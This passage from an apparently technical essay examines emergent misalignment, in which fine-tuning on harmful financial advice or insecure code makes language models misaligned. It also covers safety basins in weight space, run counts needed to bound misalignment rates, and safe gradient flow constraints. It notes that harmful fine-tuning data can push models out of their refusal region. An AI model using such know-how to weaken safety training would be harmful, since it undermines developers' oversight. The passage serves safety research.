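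Rao and colleagues looked for the sharp transition in a 14-billion-weight model by training it alternately on harmful and sound financial advice. Like Turner and colleagues, they trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the original weights unchanged. They compared the direction in which the adapter moved over five steps with its direction over the next five. In the first phase of training the direction changed abruptly at around step 200, but the model's behaviour did not change at that point, and later phases showed no abrupt change in direction. The model did become misaligned. Training on 40 examples of sound advice seemed to remove the misalignment permanently, but the sound answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When Rao and colleagues used answers of similar length, they could make the model misaligned again.

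This is evidence, from a single base model, against a dependable warning sign in the weights. It does not show that behaviour changes gradually. In Schreiber and Goldstein's largest model, alignment held until step 8 and then fell steeply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, notes that a network's behaviour and internals need not change at the same time or equally abruptly.

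One test of the claim about the general solution found no clear exception. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice with several step-size schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the step size. They searched for pairs of runs in which one had a lower training loss and also behaved better on other subjects. The largest such gap was small and shrank as they sampled more answers, as would be expected from sampling error. The schedules may all have led to the same minimum, so this result does not show that training cannot reach a narrow solution.

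Where misconduct appears depends strongly on the fine-tuning data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how similarly the original model represents a test question and the fine-tuning data. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions closer to the data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Rewriting the data in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, in experiments on synthetic tasks, misalignment spread more to tasks that the aligned model had learned well. A test that uses only questions far from the training data could therefore support a false claim that training avoids misconduct.

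### The safety basin

A safety basin is a region of weight space around an aligned model in which the model keeps refusing harmful requests. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, found one around each of four open models with seven or eight billion weights. They moved the weights in random directions and counted how many of 80 harmful requests the model answered. The count stayed low near the original weights, then jumped sharply at a certain distance, while general ability declined gradually. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved the models out of the basin, and models that stayed inside it remained safe.

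A basin that looks wide in random directions can be very narrow in one particular direction. Suppose a model with seven billion weights becomes unsafe when its weights move one unit in a single direction. A random move of length 10,000 typically covers only 0.12 units in that direction, so the model would almost always pass a test that uses random moves. The direction of fine-tuning depends on the data, and harmful data can move the weights straight towards the unsafe region.

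*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the basin to bound the loss of safety in any direction. Its example is Qwen2.5-7B, which keeps an average safety score of at least 0.9 when every weight receives random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. The noise moves the weights by about 250 units in total. The standard bound for Gaussian noise then guarantees a score of

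Φ(1.28 − d/0.003)

after fine-tuning has moved the weights a distance d, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 0.61 at d = 0.003 and only 0.02 at d = 0.01. If fine-tuning changed each of the seven billion weights by just one millionth, d would be 0.08 and the guarantee would be worthless. Even the useful values apply to the fine-tuned model with noise added, not to the model that a developer would release.

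### How many runs are enough?

If training enters a region with probability q, the chance that n independent runs all stay out is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest entry rate that n clean runs fail to exclude at 95% confidence:

| Runs, none of which enter | Entry rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Most studies of language models use few training runs, which puts them near the top of the table. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), for example, used five seeds for models with 7 to 20 billion weights but only one for models with 70 billion, because of the cost. That was enough to create and study misaligned models, as the paper intended, but a claim that training avoids misalignment would need many more runs.

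The runs must vary everything that the claim covers. Sixty fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model don't test the claim for other pretrained models, and 720 answers from one fine-tuned model count as one run. An imperfect test also weakens the bound on how often runs enter the region. If the test detects only 80% of entries, 60 runs with no detected entries give an upper bound of about 6.1%.

Brief entries into a region are easy to miss between checkpoints. A developer who saved every second step of the one-weight run at step size 0.19 would never see a negative x.

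Comparisons between methods also need repeated runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates from the spread of its three runs that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per method, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

### Does the verdict depend on what the flow leaves out?

A developer can test whether finite steps or minibatch noise caused a run's result by shrinking the step size, enlarging the batch, or branching the run from a checkpoint.

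A test that shrinks the step size has to keep the total training time fixed, by taking proportionally more steps and stretching any schedule to match. Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of its usual value, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task. Unless they also took about 33 times as many steps, this shortened the training time, so we can't tell from the result whether large steps cause the misalignment or whether gradient flow would also reach it given more time.

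The batch should grow while the step size stays the same, because increasing both by the same factor leaves the noise term of the SDE unchanged. A larger batch also uses more data per step, so a developer with a fixed dataset must allow for extra passes through it.

The two-weight example with label noise shows how the tests work. Suppose someone claims that a run from (2, 0.1) keeps a² − w² above 1 for 200 units of time:

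| Training | a² − w² at the end | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, one example per step, step size 0.1 | 0.015 | fails |
| SGD, one example per step, step size 0.01 | about 2.4 | holds |
| Both examples per step, step size 0.1 | 3.95 | holds |
| Gradient flow | 3.99 | holds |

Either change reverses the result, which suggests that the cause is noise acting through finite steps. In the earlier run without noise at step size 0.6, only a smaller step would have reversed it. If neither change does, the cause is probably something the flow shares with real training, such as the data, the architecture or the starting weights. All these comparisons still depend on the time limit. At step size 0.01, the difference would fall below 1 after about 550 units of time.

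For Adam, shrinking the steps while keeping the memory fixed leads to Adam's own limit instead of gradient flow. Comparing runs at different step sizes then shows whether step size matters, but gradient flow could still give a different result even if the runs agree. A small reduction in step size can also make barrier crossings many orders of magnitude rarer, so seeing none at smaller steps is only weak evidence that a long run at the original step size would have none.

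Branching a run from saved checkpoints can show when in training it becomes settled whether the run will enter the region. Following Frankle and colleagues, a developer saves checkpoints at, for example, 0%, 5%, 20% and 50% of training and continues each one 20 times with different minibatches. If 6 of the 20 branches from the 0% checkpoint enter the region but none from the 20% checkpoint do, the risk on this trajectory has probably fallen, although an entry rate as high as 14% could still produce 20 branches with no entries. The developer then has to repeat the test from other starting points, since all 20 branches of another run might enter the region. To separate sensitivity to the current weights from the effect of later noise, the developer can change the weights slightly and keep the minibatches identical, as Kwok and colleagues did.

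If the developer changes the training data, the earlier result no longer applies. A few dozen steps of fine-tuning can move a pretrained model to another region, even though it may have settled firmly into one.

### Keeping a run inside a region

Repeated runs can only bound how often training enters a forbidden region, but a condition on each step can rule out entry altogether. If no update is longer than G before it is multiplied by the step size η, a step cannot cross the region's boundary from a distance greater than ηG. In the one-weight example, a step has length 10η|x| and the distance to zero is |x|, so descent never changes the sign of x if η is below 0.1. At η = 0.19, the step is longer than the distance to zero, and x changes sign.

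Runs can also approach the boundary gradually, so every minibatch update v has to meet a stricter version of Nagumo's condition within ηG of it. If the allowed region is where g ≤ 0, and the curvature of g is at most κ, it is enough that

∇g · v ≥ ηκG²/2

there. The right-hand side allows for a boundary that bends away during a straight step.

Gradient clipping makes it easy to limit G for SGD. With a clipping threshold of 1 and a step size of 0.001, a run that starts 0.5 units from the boundary needs at least 500 steps to reach it. Clipping does not limit Adam in the same way, because Adam rescales the gradient after it is clipped. If Adam moves each of a billion weights by 0.00001, the step has a length of about 0.32.

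Instead of checking that training respects a boundary, one can change the training so that it must. Allibhoy and Cortés (2022), in *Control Barrier Function Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*, do this with the safe gradient flow:

dθ/dt = −∇L − u∇g

The number u is close to zero deep inside the region, so training follows the ordinary gradient. Near the boundary, u grows just enough to keep the path inside. For a single constraint, u is the smallest non-negative number for which g rises no faster than −αg, where α is a positive constant, so the permitted speed towards the boundary shrinks to zero as the path approaches it.

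In the two-weight example, suppose we require w ≤ 0.3 and set α = 1. Starting from (2, 0.1), ordinary gradient flow would take w to 0.49. The safe flow instead slows w as it approaches 0.3, while a continues to grow, and ends at (3.33, 0.3). The constraint holds throughout, and the final policy is still "return the input". If we instead limit the policy itself by requiring aw ≤ 0.8, the safe flow stops at the boundary with a loss of 0.02, because this limit rules out the correct policy.

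With finite steps, a curved boundary needs an extra margin, as in the condition above. Momentum makes it harder to keep weights within a region, since it can carry them across the boundary unless the correction starts early. *Accelerated Safe Gradient Flow* (2026) studies safe gradient flow with acceleration. AdamW, a practical optimiser, already enforces one such region, its box.

Writing down g is harder. A limit on one weight can be written as a formula, but nobody has a formula for the set of honest models. *AsFT* (2025), which tries to keep fine-tuning within the safety basin, defines the basin by the success rate of attacks when the weights move in two random directions. Training that stays within such a boundary passes the test that defines it, but may still produce a model that is harmful in ways the test does not measure.

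### Larger models

All these tests take the least compute on small models, but the results may not hold for large ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that capabilities can appear after a small increase in size or training time, so tests of intermediate checkpoints and trends fitted to smaller models offer only limited assurance.

Schreiber and Goldstein's results show how this could mislead a developer. Someone who fine-tuned only the study's models below 70 billion weights on insecure code would have found no consistent misalignment, but two of the larger models developed it with both seeds. The size at which misalignment appears also depends on the data. The apparent threshold for insecure code was 200 billion weights, but Rao and colleagues produced misalignment in a 14-billion-weight model with financial advice.

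Other measurements also change with scale. Frankle and colleagues' ResNet-50, trained on a harder task, became insensitive to minibatch order much later in training than their ResNet-20, so a developer cannot assume that large and small runs reach this point at the same fraction of training. Peng and colleagues found wider safety basins in larger models, but only along random directions. If a model is so expensive that its developer can train it only once, a run that avoids the region still cannot rule out an entry rate as high as 95%. A tighter bound requires assumptions about how smaller runs relate to that one.
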